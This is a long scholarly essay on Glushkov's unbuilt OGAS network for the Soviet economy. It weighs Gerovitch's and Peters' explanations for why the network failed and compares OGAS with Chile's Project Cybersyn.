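# Viktor Glushkov in later scholarship: Gerovitch, Peters and the revival of socialist cybernetics

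## Glushkov's network plan and Gerovitch's history of Soviet cybernetics

Viktor Glushkov (1923–1982) was a Soviet mathematician and computer scientist who spent his last twenty years promoting OGAS, the All-State Automated System, a national computer network to help run the planned economy. He worked on abstract algebra until 1956, when he moved to Kiev to direct a computing laboratory, which by 1962 had grown into the Institute of Cybernetics of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations, above all through feedback, which means using information about a system's results to correct what it does next. The Soviet government never built OGAS as he designed it, and he was still lobbying for it when he died on 30 January 1982. Historians returned to him partly because more information became available.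 The design was secret until 1977, and much of Soviet computing stayed closed to authors until the early 1990s. By then the internet was spreading, which made an abandoned Soviet plan for a national network more interesting. The media scholar Benjamin Peters used previously unknown archival material for a 2016 book that treats OGAS as the last and most ambitious of several Soviet network projects.

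In *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, the engineer Boris Malinovsky (2010) printed memoirs that Glushkov dictated to his daughter Olga between 3 and 11 January 1982, covering OGAS on the last two days. The account is vivid but shaky, since Glushkov was in intensive care with a brain tumour and Malinovsky was a colleague and open admirer. It also contains slips, such as a reference to the 26th Party Congress (1981) where the context calls for the 24th (1971). Glushkov recalled that officials burned the economic half of his 1964 proposal and let his institute keep no copy, so nobody can check his memory of that half against the document.

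### The design of OGAS

When Glushkov began work on his network, the economist Vasily Nemchinov and his students already had a plan for computing centres in the big cities. Staff from economic institutions would bring their problems to a centre, run their calculations there and take the results back. Glushkov thought this was far too limited. His institute had already processed data sent by radio link from a research ship in the Atlantic, and he wanted the same remote access for the whole economy.

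He described a system with two levels. At the lower level, local centres in large enterprises and ministries, and shared centres for small enterprises, would collect economic data where it arose. At the upper level, main centres in the large industrial cities would exchange data over wide-band channels, fast enough to copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok directly onto a tape in Moscow. The records would form a common data bank, which an authorised user could query from any point in the network after an automatic identity check. Under the existing system, by contrast, the Central Statistical Department gathered paper reports through its regional offices and processed them on mechanical calculators dating from 1939.

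Glushkov left much less detail about what would travel back down the network. His mathematical models for managing the economy needed a regular flow of data, and he wanted to coordinate production programmes across the whole country. In *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), Slava Gerovitch, a historian of science at MIT, writes that Soviet economic cyberneticians regarded planning as one giant feedback system, in which regional centres would collect, process and redistribute data. In principle, then, a shortfall at one factory would show up in the network, and planners could revise the targets of the factories that depended on its output.

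Glushkov's plan also included electronic money. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, approved the rest of the plan but advised him to drop this part, since it would cause controversy and the system could work without it. Glushkov agreed and sent the Party's Central Committee a separate letter about it. The committee discussed the idea several times but made no decision.

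The numbers all go back to Glushkov, whether he dictated them or Malinovsky reported them, and the two versions do not quite match:

| | Glushkov's dictated recollections | Malinovsky's own narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Main centres | nearly 100 in the first draft; elsewhere "one to two hundred" | about 200 |
| Local centres | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Time to build | three five-year plans | 15 to 20 years |
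| Cost | 20 billion roubles | about 20 billion roubles |
| Return | over 5 billion roubles in the first five years, on 5 billion invested; at least 100 billion after fifteen | would begin to pay for itself in five years |

The 100 billion figure is a promoter's forecast, and the memoirs do not explain how it was derived. Glushkov called it conservative. He was franker about the difficulty, telling Alexei Kosygin, his main patron in the government, that OGAS would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined.

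Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister, had put Glushkov in charge of a government commission in November 1962. Glushkov visited at least a hundred factories, mines and farms in 1963 and in June 1964 submitted a plan from which the commission had already cut the economic half. The Central Statistical Department and then Gosplan, the state planning committee, reworked the remainder until 1968 without result. News of the American ARPANET revived the project. Glushkov remembered that the decisive Politburo session took place while Kosygin was in Egypt for President Nasser's funeral, which puts it on 1 October 1970. The members refused to fund the full plan, for reasons that historians still dispute, but approved a network of computing centres without the economic models. In 1971 the 24th Party Congress called for more ASUs (computerised management systems for a single enterprise, ministry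 or sector) with the aim of creating a nationwide system for collecting and processing information. Glushkov recalled that the first public mention of OGAS came in the proceedings of that congress.

### Newspeak and cyberspeak

In 1952 the Soviet press was calling cybernetics an imperialist fraud, and nobody could have proposed a plan like Glushkov's to a minister, but ten years later a minister asked for one. Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002) is the fullest history of that reversal, told as a history of language. He argues that Soviet cybernetics was a social movement for radical reform in science and society, whose followers treated the language of computing as a language of objectivity and truth.

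Gerovitch borrows George Orwell's word "newspeak" for the official ideological language of late Stalinism. Terms such as "formalism", "idealism" and "reactionary" were serious accusations with very little fixed meaning, so a critic could accuse a mathematician of formalism one week and a linguist the next. "Cyberspeak" is the language that formed around the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues at ten meetings between 1946 and 1953. They took terms from separate fields (feedback from control engineering, information and noise from communications, entropy from thermodynamics) and applied them all to machines, organisms and societies. They described the body as a self-correcting mechanism and the brain as a computer. In the Soviet Union, cyberspeak had the added appeal of sounding precise and politically neutral.

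In Gerovitch's book, as Klaus Galensa noted in a review for Computing Reviews, both languages are strategies that scientists developed to cope with their political situation and turn it to their advantage. Gerovitch does not portray scientists as passive victims of the first language who were then liberated by the second. His earlier article, *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001), describes such strategies among researchers who were ordered both to overtake Western science and to destroy it as ideologically corrupt. Some followed the biologist Trofim Lysenko and "ideologised" their field, tying rivals' theories to the class enemy. Others split each Western theory into an objective core, which they kept, and a philosophical shell, which they loudly condemned.

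Computer engineers took the second route. They built machines for the military and avoided Wiener's comparisons between computers and minds. This narrowed their idea of what a computer was for, since they could safely use one for mathematical physics but not to model biological or social processes. This is some of the best evidence that the choice of words had practical effects, because it changed which problems people used computers to solve.

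The history falls into three periods, beginning with rejection from 1948 to 1953. Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015) recounts that in May 1950 the journalist Boris Agapov attacked *Time* magazine for a cover showing an American computer under the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" Research libraries then withdrew Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics*. The attacks contradicted one another, since critics in the same campaign called cybernetics both a pseudo-science and an effective tool for building automated weapons.

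In the second period, from 1955 to 1964, the Soviet Union embraced cybernetics as a science of reform. Fields that had suffered under Stalin came back under new names, genetics as "biological cybernetics" and structural linguistics as "cybernetic linguistics". Mathematical economics became "economic cybernetics", and its practitioners described the whole Soviet economy as a cybernetic system of interconnected control loops. The Party wrote cybernetics into its 1961 programme, and newspapers called computers "machines of communism". Glushkov received his commission the following year, and his plan was to build a network based on economic cybernetics.

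In the third period, from 1964 to 1980, state administrators adopted the language of cybernetics. Under Leonid Brezhnev, officials found that they could talk about control, optimisation and the "scientific management of society" without changing who gave orders to whom. Gerovitch calls the resulting language "CyberNewspeak", in which officials used the reformers' vocabulary as emptily as the slogans it had once challenged.

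### The 1955 article

The article "The Main Features of Cybernetics", published in the journal *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy), is a convenient marker of the turn from the first period to the second. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, reads it closely and reconstructs its origins. In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, a young military engineer, found Wiener's book in the secret library of a design bureau and decided that the official line was wrong. He drafted a defence of cybernetics with his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov. They recruited Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician who was deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy and had worked on the Soviet bomb.

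The three translated Wiener into language that sounded like respectable Soviet theory. His "feedback mechanism" became "the theory of feedback", the principles of digital computing became "the theory of automatic high-speed electronic calculating machines", and cybernetic models of human thinking became "the theory of self-organizing logical processes". They used the word "theory" six times in their definition of the field, which Peters suggests may have been meant to distance it from American pragmatism. Wherever comparing minds with machines risked raising philosophical questions, they reminded readers that the comparison was only "from a functional point of view". They also made the computer their basic model of a control system, whereas Wiener had used self-correcting mechanical devices. That choice outlasted the politics, and *kibernetika* is still close to a synonym for computing in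 Russian.

Besides using neutral vocabulary, the article defended cybernetics by presenting Wiener as a critic of capitalism, citing the Soviet hero Ivan Pavlov on conditioned reflexes, and closing with a ritual call to unmask hostile ideology. It even suggested that reactionaries abroad might have staged the ideological fuss over cybernetics to mislead Soviet engineers. It thus turned newspeak against the people who normally used it. The next article in the same issue, by the feared Stalinist ideologue Ernest Kolman, gave cybernetics a Russian and Soviet ancestry. In a lecture the year before, Kolman had argued that capitalists would hardly pay for institutes and congresses devoted to nonsense.

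So the change of words did protect people, but it had help. Sobolev's standing counted for a great deal. So did the Party's science officials, who told Kitov and Lyapunov that attitudes to cybernetics had to change, though not all at once, and that they should give public lectures before publishing. Stalin's death in March 1953 mattered more than any of this. (Even here the timing is a little untidy. Peters dates the authors' first visit to the journal to 1952, and its editors agreed in principle to publish, provided the Party gave permission.)

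Kitov also links Soviet cybernetics to OGAS. In 1959 he proposed a single computer network for the armed forces and the civilian economy, which would have meant reorganising the Defence Ministry's computers. Although he had helped make the vocabulary of cybernetics safe to use in 1955, by Malinovsky's account he lost his post and his Party membership over the report, which sharply criticised the ministry.

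### How much can language explain?

Peters accepts Gerovitch's three periods, adding a subdivision at 1959, and takes much of his evidence from Gerovitch's book, so his article tests the interpretation more than the facts. He argues that Soviet cybernetics followed an ordinary course by Soviet standards. The early campaign against it was anti-American and had little to do with cybernetics itself, and similar campaigns targeted genetics, structural linguistics, relativity and Linus Pauling's theory of chemical bonds. There is no direct evidence that Stalin took part in the campaign against cybernetics. The later decline also looks ordinary. The Academy of Sciences at first divided cybernetics into eight sections, and by 1967 these had multiplied to include psychology, transport and law, while leading figures could not agree on a definition. One biologist described putting a letter in the wrong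 envelope as "a complete cybernetics". Peters places this history in a longer pattern of early brilliance followed by stagnation, which the historian Loren Graham found in Russian technology from cannon-casting to nuclear power.

Peters is convincing on the first period, and Gerovitch hardly disagrees, since his chapter "Normal Pseudo-Science" treats the campaigns as rituals. Peters also borrows Graham's point that the health of Soviet science followed funding more closely than freedom, which is a problem for anyone who gives a new language too much of the credit. The long pattern is less useful because it is loose enough to fit almost any technology that rose and then fell, and Peters himself names the space programme as an exception. He also declines to call Soviet cybernetics a failure, because nobody knows how the country would have fared without it. That caution is fair for an intellectual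 movement but not for OGAS, which had a budget, a schedule and a specified network that nobody built.

The history of language explains the beginning of OGAS much better than its end. It accounts for how an algebraist in Kiev could propose putting the economy on computers and get a hearing from Kosygin. It also helps explain the plan's size, since people who describe the economy as one control system will tend to want one system to control it. But Glushkov's commission cut the economic half of his proposal by the middle of 1964, when Khrushchev was still in power and official enthusiasm for cybernetics was near its height. If the standing of the language had decided the matter, the whole plan should have gone through then.

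American intelligence analysts mistakenly judged Soviet engineering by what the Soviets said about it. In 1964 the CIA reported that architects and engineers were drawing up plans for the Moscow centre of an automated economic information system. Gerovitch recounts in Baltic Worlds that the institute responsible for developing that system was crammed into a few rooms and had no computer. It got its first computer in 1967, which was slow and unreliable and was installed in a local high school, and its first "network" consisted of two computers.

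Gerovitch says the reform failed because computerised decision-making threatened the existing hierarchy and agencies stalled it with endless reviews. He does not blame language for the failure, but he still gives discourse a part in his explanation. He argues that Americans absorbed the cybernetic way of thinking without noticing it and built a modest network for sharing computers between research groups, while Soviet cyberneticians announced a grand reform and ran into politics. This difference in ambition is real and probably mattered. But by his own account cyberspeak spread in both countries, so it cannot explain why only the United States built a network.

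Glushkov recalled that before the 25th Party Congress in 1976, opponents tried to delete the term "OGAS" from the draft resolution. He wrote to the Central Committee proposing that the ministries build their separate systems first and join them into OGAS later, and the committee accepted his proposal.

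## Why the Soviet network was not built: Gerovitch and Peters

The ministries built many separate systems in the 1970s and never joined them into OGAS. Gerovitch and Peters have both tried to explain why a state that planned its economy from Moscow could not build a single network for that planning. Where their explanations agree, they do not independently confirm each other, because Peters drew on Gerovitch's work. Peters (2016) recalls in *How Not to Network a Nation* that his question began in 2007 with a footnote about a CIA report on a Soviet "unified information network". The following year Gerovitch emailed him a draft article that, Peters writes, "became the basis for this book".

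### Gerovitch: the users decide what the tool is for

Gerovitch's article *InterNyet: Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network* appeared in *History and Technology* in 2008. He follows several network proposals of the 1960s and 1970s through the Party and government agencies that debated and revised them, and looks for the politics in apparently technical plans.

The argument starts from the premise that whoever holds the economic data and decides what to calculate from them has some power over the people who supply the data and carry out the results. A plan for a national network was therefore a plan to redistribute power, even when its promoters described it as engineering. But the promoters had no authority to reorganise anything. They needed approval, money and machines from the agencies whose work they wanted to change, and those agencies would also be the main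 users of the computers. The agencies could therefore decide what the computers were for, and they chose purposes that left their own position intact. Gerovitch writes, in a sentence quoted in the blog post *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), that the cyberneticians hoped to reform the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined".

On Gerovitch's account, an agency could welcome computers, spend heavily on them and still defeat economic reform. The network was meant to serve a new way of running the economy, so when the idea of a general economic reform withered, he wrote in Baltic Worlds, the network "no longer had a definite purpose".

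The argument is less clear about the Politburo, which might have gained from better information about its own ministries and could in principle give them orders. Peters explains why those orders did not work.

### Peters: competition that nobody regulated

Peters begins by contrasting the official command economy, a pyramid in which orders went down and reports came up, with the one people worked in, which he calls a "heterarchy". He takes the term from the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the sociologist David Stark, and uses it for an arrangement in which every member faces several competing standards of value. A factory director, for instance, might have to satisfy a ministry, a local Party committee and the suppliers who did the factory favours, with no agreed way of ranking them.

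Informal dealing kept such an economy going. In a review of the book, Mamali (2017) highlights the *tolkachi* ("pushers"), fixers who obtained supplies outside the official plan without challenging the plan itself. OGAS would have recorded what factories actually had and delivered, so it threatened both the informal favours and the formal powers of nearly everyone it would connect. Officials were free to resist because the system was so confused. Peters concludes that Soviet network projects "stumbled" on unregulated competition among self-interested institutions, while ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, had well-managed state subsidies and a collaborative research environment.

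In an interview with the anthropologist Ilana Gershon, Peters also rejected three familiar explanations: censorship, backward technology and an inefficient hierarchy. He seems to dismiss the technology too quickly. The armed forces did have computer networks, but OGAS required equipping thousands of civilian centres, and in 1968, according to Gerovitch, the whole of Lithuania had nine computers. Yee (2017), reviewing *How Not to Network a Nation*, complains that Peters does not discuss Soviet computing and telecommunications in general. A shortage of computers cannot explain why the ministries later bought so many that could not exchange data, but it would have delayed OGAS under any administration.

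Yee also finds "heterarchy" too vague to be useful. The complaint is fair, but Peters can make his argument without the word. He has to show that agencies gained by refusing to cooperate and that nobody above them could make them cooperate.

### Kitov's letters and the military's money

Anatoly Kitov, the officer who had helped rehabilitate cybernetics in 1955, was the first to run into this problem. According to the online Computer Museum, he described a joint state network of thousands of computing centres in a popular brochure in 1958, several years before Glushkov's plan. Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the military needed powerful computing centres in case of war, but their spare capacity could be used for economic problems in peacetime. The military replied that it did not want to combine military and civilian work in the same facilities.

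Kitov wrote to Khrushchev twice in 1959. He sent the first letter in January. Khrushchev never saw it, but it reached Leonid Brezhnev, then a Central Committee secretary, and Yee counts it as a success. The second, sent in the autumn, was the report that attacked the Defence Ministry, and Kitov lost his post and his Party membership because of it. A colleague's memoir, the Computer Museum's *Remembering Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov*, dates both losses to mid-June 1960.

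Kitov had already proposed linking the country's computers in January, and kept his job. He lost it after he criticised his superiors and went over their heads. This order of events casts doubt on the common account that he was punished for inventing a network. His dismissal is better evidence of what happened to people who bypassed a ministry than of anyone fearing the network itself.

In the mid-1960s, economists at the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow asked the Defence Ministry to open the network it was building to civilian use. The institute's director, Nikolai Fedorenko, recalled the ministry's refusal in a memoir that Gerovitch cites. The military said it received all the development money it asked for, while the economists received nothing: "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." The institute soon dropped the national system and turned to mathematical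 models of an optimal economy, which did not require access to other organisations' computers.

This is a disappointed man's recollection, written down some thirty years later. If it is accurate, it supports Peters better than almost anything else in the story. The Defence Ministry refused because sharing would have put its comfortable budget at risk, not to protect a secret or an ideology. Refusing made sense for the ministry, even though the state ended up paying for computers it could not use fully.

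### The meeting of 1 October 1970

Peters' book describes the Politburo's discussion of OGAS. Brezhnev, by then the Party's general secretary, and Kosygin, by then the prime minister, were both absent. Mamali recounts that Glushkov had to listen to a speech about a poultry farm where a computer switched the lights on and off and played music when a hen laid an egg, and where egg production had gone up. In Peters' words, the project ended the day "neither fully rejected nor approved".

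The speaker was the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, and accounts of his motives differ. In the memoirs that Malinovsky printed, Glushkov said that Garbuzov had turned Kosygin against the new state committee that was to run OGAS, by warning him that the Party's Central Committee would use it to check up on his government. Peters reports a rumour that Garbuzov threatened to wreck the reform if a rival agency, the Central Statistical Department, kept control of it. Both versions are hearsay, and Glushkov admitted that he learned his own only later. In both, the quarrel was over who would control OGAS, and neither requires anyone to have doubted that the computers would work.

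The two men's absence probably mattered less than the scene suggests. Kosygin's patronage had not got the plan past the statisticians and planners in the 1960s, and the Party congress's endorsement in 1971 did not stop the ministries from acting independently. A vote in favour would have given Glushkov a budget and a committee, but he would still have needed each ministry to hand over its data.

### What the ministries built instead

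The refusal did not stop spending on computers. Holland (1971), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, an American digest of Soviet computing news published by the RAND Corporation, reported that the 1971 state plan raised computer production by 20 per cent and that some 30 automated management systems for entire industries or sectors were under way. Gerovitch writes in *Nautilus* that the ministries did not want to share information or the power to make decisions, so each created its own system, incompatible with the others, and the management structure stayed as it was.

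The strongest evidence for Gerovitch's explanation is that officials bought a great many computers and used them for their ministries' existing work. They would have bought few if they had simply disliked computers. The CIA had misread the same pattern in a 1966 report, which identified 350 computer centres that "might become nodes" of a national network. Gerovitch says that such centres rarely had more than one machine and had no links to any network.

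He reports that roughly 4 billion documents a year circulated through the Soviet economy in the early 1970s, and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, after the drive to computerise. That is a 200-fold rise, to some 3,000 documents a year for every Soviet citizen. He adds that a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures for approval to produce an ordinary flat iron.

Gerovitch cites no source for these figures and does not define a "document". Three thousand a year for every person in the country is about eight a day, and to get there from 4 billion the total would have had to grow by more than 40 per cent every year for over a decade. The later count may have included computer records or single entries that the earlier one left out. Even if both numbers are right, they are not evidence that computers caused the increase, because nobody knows how much paper the same ministries would have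 produced without them. The 60 signatures have nothing to do with computers. At most, the figures support the conclusion that computerisation did not reduce the paperwork, which was one of the things its promoters had promised.

These complaints also don't count against OGAS in particular, since they describe the separate systems that the government built instead. A supporter of Glushkov could say that a common data bank would have saved factories from reporting the same numbers to several offices. Gerovitch's other complaint, that lower officials distorted the information they sent up to make themselves look good, is harder to answer, because a faster network would have carried the same false reports to Moscow sooner. The American economist Kenneth Arrow had raised a related doubt in 1962, when he advised the Kennedy administration on Soviet cybernetics. He wrote that the Soviets were already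 collecting extensive economic data, but that nobody had worked out how to make good use of it.

Kitova and Vladimir Kitov, Anatoly's son, maintain in *History of the Automated Systems for Managing the National Economy* that Anatoly's project and OGAS "were not failures", given their effect on the later digital economy in Russia. That may be true of the training and software that came out of the work, but Glushkov set a different standard, which was a working national network.

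### Did the capitalists behave like socialists?

Peters sums up his comparison with ARPANET: "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists." The claim about the capitalists is partly right. ARPANET was publicly funded through the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), and its researchers had a lot of freedom. Marvin Minsky, who ran one of the groups at MIT, recalled that the funding came with "no constraints and no committees".

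The Americans did not cooperate at first, however. Gerovitch recounts in Baltic Worlds that each ARPA-funded group built its own computing system, incompatible with the rest, as the Soviet ministries would a few years later. In 1963 J. C. R. Licklider, who headed the ARPA office that funded the groups, wrote to them urging them to standardise, and Robert Taylor, who headed the office from 1965 to 1969, took practical steps to connect them. Because the office funded all the groups, it could press them to cooperate. It also asked for much less than OGAS would have, since laboratories that joined ARPANET shared some computing time, whereas ministries that joined OGAS would have had to open their books.

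American institutions could obstruct a good idea too. Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, worked out packet switching, in which a network splits a message into small blocks that can travel by different routes. Gottlieb (2016), in *Soviet or Internet*, points out that by Peters' own account Baran gave up after getting no support from the military establishment, and that the Americans used the method only after British researchers had arrived at it separately. The idea survived because other people were free to try it elsewhere, which looks more like an advantage of having several sponsors than of behaving like socialists.

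The Soviet half of the line is weaker, because ministries fought over budgets and authority but had no customers to lose and could not go bankrupt. Graham (2017), reviewing *How Not to Network a Nation*, objects that Peters seems to treat conflicts of interest as peculiar to capitalism. In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, Peters told Hutchings that defenders of capitalism think the line gives the socialist state too much credit, while defenders of socialism think it means that socialism can exist only inside capitalism. He intended it as an invitation to get beyond both ways of thinking. The joke is an odd way to do that, since it only works for readers who still think in those categories. It would be better to drop the labels and say that an American agency could coordinate the researchers it paid, while no Soviet body managed to coordinate the ministries.

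Yee explains the contrast more simply. OGAS was a giant project tied to rebuilding the whole Soviet economy, while the early ARPANET was a plaything for graduate students, with no set goals, in a country rich enough to have spare computers and telephone lines. This fits Gerovitch's point about modest American aims, and it is a serious problem for Peters. To isolate the effect of institutions, he would need to compare two projects of similar size and purpose, but ARPANET was for sharing computers and OGAS was meant to run an economy.

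### Could it have gone otherwise?

Gottlieb thinks Peters asked a pointless question, because the Soviet Union had no part of society independent of the state and so could not have had a civilian network like the internet. On this view, Peters "only finds what is obvious from the beginning". The objection works against the idea that Soviet citizens could have had an open internet in 1975, but Glushkov wanted a state network for state business, with access for authorised users, and that needed no independent society. The Politburo also approved part of his plan, which suggests that the outcome was not obvious to everybody.

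Gilbey (2016), reviewing *How Not to Network a Nation*, looks to the design. The planned network was complex, multi-tiered and rigidly directed, in his view almost the opposite of the flexible packet-switched networks then under development in the West. Peters' description to Gershon partly answers this. Apart from one short-lived proposal, the Soviet projects resembled "decentralized pyramids", with a command centre in Moscow but direct remote access between any two authorised points. So the plans were less centralised than Gilbey suggests. They could still have been fragile, and Yee notes that Peters never establishes whether the planners got as far as addressing and routing, the rules by which data find their way across a network. Either way, a design flaw would explain a network that broke down in use, and this one never got that far. Gilbey also suggests that ARPANET "signed the death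 warrant" for the Soviet plan, when by Glushkov's account news of ARPANET revived it. (He is fairer to the Soviets on another point, recalling that Western commercial networks were a tangle of incompatible standards until the 1980s.)

Graham raises a deeper objection to Peters, whom he reads as believing that OGAS was a real "path not taken". He replies that institutional rivalry was built into the Soviet system and could not have been removed. He argues that people in capitalist societies fight over money, while people in socialist ones fight over prestige and influence, using their institutions as weapons. The same ambition does far more damage to a planned economy, which, unlike a capitalist one, cannot work without substantial cooperation between institutions.

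Peters told Hutchings that he saw no need to choose between structure and chance. He thought the institutional unrest that stopped the network also left the system loose enough for someone to have built it. Graham has the stronger argument, at least for OGAS. Looseness helps a promoter to start a project, and both Kitov and Glushkov got surprisingly far by writing letters and making friends, but finishing the network required many agencies to give up something valuable for many years. Still, Graham's argument goes too far if it means that Soviet institutions could never cooperate, because they built nuclear weapons and a space programme. In those cases the leadership wanted a definite product and paid whatever it cost. OGAS, by contrast, had to be built by the ministries that the finished system would have exposed.

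### Where the two historians part

Both historians hold that the main obstacles were political and describe the ministries as fiefdoms. They disagree about what was wrong with the state above the ministries. In Nautilus, Gerovitch blames narrow channels of "centralized, hierarchical distribution" and writes that feedback control led to stagnation when a single agency controlled it. Peters told Gershon that the Soviet Union was too messy in administrative practice, rather than too top-down or too rigidly hierarchical.

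Within each ministry, computer systems served the existing chain of command, as Gerovitch says. But nobody had effective command across the ministries, as Peters argues, and this is hard to reconcile with Gerovitch's "single controlling agency". Peters therefore better explains why nobody joined the systems together, while Gerovitch better explains why they changed so little where they did operate.

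The two explanations also imply different conditions for success. If Peters is right, a sponsor with enough money and authority over the rival agencies might have got the network built. On Gerovitch's view, that sponsor would also have had to change how the economy was managed, or the ministries would have used the network to carry on as before.

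## Glushkov's OGAS and Beer's Cybersyn compared

While Soviet ministries were building their separate systems, a much smaller team in Chile tried to connect the country's factories to one computer. The British management consultant Stafford Beer and a Chilean team built Project Cybersyn between 1971 and 1973, under the socialist president Salvador Allende, to monitor and manage nationalised industry. Vehlken (2022) illustrates the project's glamorous reputation with headlines such as "The Socialist Internet". Rhizome's *Project Cybersyn* repeats the usual contrast with OGAS, in which the Chileans hoped to avoid the "top-down methods of the Soviet model". That contrast fits Beer's intentions better than it fits the system his team managed to run.

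By the end of 1971 Allende's government had taken over the major mining firms and 68 other companies, and was struggling to keep track of them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who held the third-highest post in CORFO, the state development agency, had read Beer's books on cybernetics in business and wrote to him for advice. In *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, Medina (2006) recounts that Beer explained his plan to Allende that November. Allende insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic".

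### How Beer designed it

Cybersyn followed Beer's viable system model, which describes an organisation as nested, partly autonomous units linked by five kinds of control function. In a firm, System 1 consists of the plants that do the work, and System 2 carries information between them. System 3 runs current operations, System 4 plans ahead, and System 5 sets the overall direction. Each plant contains the same five functions, and the firm is itself a System 1 unit of its industry.

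Beer based this nesting on a law he took from the cybernetician Ross Ashby. A system's "variety" is the number of states it can be in, and Ashby's law holds that a controller needs as much variety as the thing it controls. A ministry cannot match the variety of hundreds of factories, so the factories have to deal with most of their own problems and pass only a few upwards. This gave Beer a technical argument for decentralisation as well as a political one.

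Engineers visited each factory, drew a flow chart of its work and chose figures to monitor, such as stocks, output and absenteeism (Beer's rough measure of "social unease"). Medina puts the number at about five per plant, while Beer, in *Brain of the Firm*, says ten or a dozen. For each figure, the engineers agreed two benchmarks with the management: capability, the best the plant could do with its existing resources, and potentiality, what it could do with investment and without its bottlenecks. If a plant makes 60 tonnes, with a capability of 80 and a potentiality of 100, its productivity is 60/80, or 0.75, its latency is 80/100, or 0.8, and its overall performance is their product, 0.6. Because these are ratios, the same program could check a cement works and a textile mill.

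The factories sent their figures to Santiago once a day by telex, a network of teleprinters. There a program called Cyberstride used Bayesian forecasting, which revises probabilities as new data arrive, to judge whether a figure was normal variation, a one-off error, a sudden jump or the start of a trend. It discarded the normal figures and sent a warning about the others to the factory, which had an agreed time to fix the problem. If the factory didn't fix it in time, an "algedonic" signal (from the Greek for pain and pleasure) went to the next level up. The levels were factory, enterprise, sector, branch and industry as a whole, and Beer thought it would be "a disgrace" if a factory's problem ever reached the minister. A factory could also have the computer watch an extra figure without revealing what the figure measured.

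An economic simulator, CHECO, would let officials test policies before adopting them. Buckermann (2016), in *On Socialist Cybernetics*, quotes the project manager Raúl Espejo, who called Cyberstride "the ear on the ground" and CHECO "the eye on the future". Beer chose simulation because he thought input-output tables, which planners usually used to record how much each industry uses of the others' products, were too static for an economy in upheaval. Officials would meet in an operations room with seven chairs and screens on the walls, and call up charts with large buttons in the armrests.

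### What was running by 1973

According to Medina, the telex network was the only part of Cybersyn that the government used regularly. The team had found 400 telex machines in storage. It also got time on one mainframe computer, which it swapped for a less busy one when delays passed 48 hours. A temporary version of Cyberstride, written in London, produced its first printout in March 1972, and the permanent version followed in November. The simulator remained experimental, and its own team was reluctant to rely on the results. The operations room was a prototype with hand-made slides and manually operated alarm displays. Beer, who finished setting it up in January 1973, wrote that "of course it was not 'running the Chilean economy'".

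Accounts of Cybersyn's coverage differ widely. Beer wrote that by about October 1972 some 400 enterprises, around 70 per cent of the "socio-industrial economy", were operating the system. Medina, citing Allende's message to Congress in May 1973, gives 26.7 per cent of nationalised firms and says those firms brought in half of the sector's revenue. Beer was probably counting firms with a telex link. He can hardly have meant that Cyberstride was checking all 400, because he also says that it was processing thirty indices in July, and ten indices per firm would have made 4,000.

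The network's great success came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Flores set up an emergency centre where officials handled about 2,000 telex messages a day. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, they used the messages to direct fuel and raw materials, track trucks and find out which roads were open. A CORFO official later credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 striking drivers. The government survived, although Allende had to bring three military officers into his cabinet.

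This testimony comes from people who were proud of the work, and nobody can say how the strike would have ended without the telexes. It is also evidence for the value of fast communication, since officials read the messages and made the decisions themselves. After the strike, CORFO used the network to compile a daily report for the president from figures a few days old. Economic statistics had previously taken six months, so this was a big improvement, and it needed very little of Beer's theory.

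During a second truck strike in August 1973, the network could locate vehicles but not protect them from attack. On 8 September Allende asked the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew him, and he died in the palace. Officers tried to understand Cybersyn but could not, and they dismantled the room.

### The same points compared

Reynolds (2017), in *The Soviet web*, writes that OGAS would have needed some 300,000 operators, whereas Cybersyn had a team of 35 in March 1972. He also converts the Soviet budget into about $333 million, but he applies a modern exchange rate to Soviet roubles. At the official 1960s rate, the budget was more than $20 billion.

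| | OGAS | Cybersyn |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The whole economy | Nationalised industry; about a quarter of its firms by May 1973 |
| Cost | About 20 billion roubles, by Glushkov's forecast | Very small for CORFO, Flores recalled; Beer's fee was $500 a day |
| Equipment | Thousands of computer centres on wide-band lines | Telex machines and time on one mainframe |
| Data | Economic records in a common data bank | A few figures per plant, once a day |
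| Who decides | Planners coordinate production nationally | The factory first, then each higher level in turn |
| Workers | Authorised workers could enter data | Workers were to help model factories and use the operations rooms |
| How far built | Separate ministry systems, never joined | Telex network in use, software in part, room and simulator as prototypes |
| What ended it | The ministries' resistance | A military coup |

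Most of the OGAS column describes a plan, while much of the Cybersyn column describes something that people put into operation. A fair comparison has to compare the two projects' plans separately from what each did in practice.

### Was Cybersyn the decentralised one?

Data and computers were more decentralised in the design of OGAS than in Cybersyn. Glushkov wanted local centres all over the country, while every Chilean factory reported to one machine in Santiago. Beer said he would have preferred a small computer in each factory, but Chile could not afford them. His explanation is believable, but the location of the machines is a poor guide to who held power. Glushkov's data bank would have let officials in Moscow see a distant factory's records, whereas Cyberstride received only a few ratios from each factory and discarded most of them.

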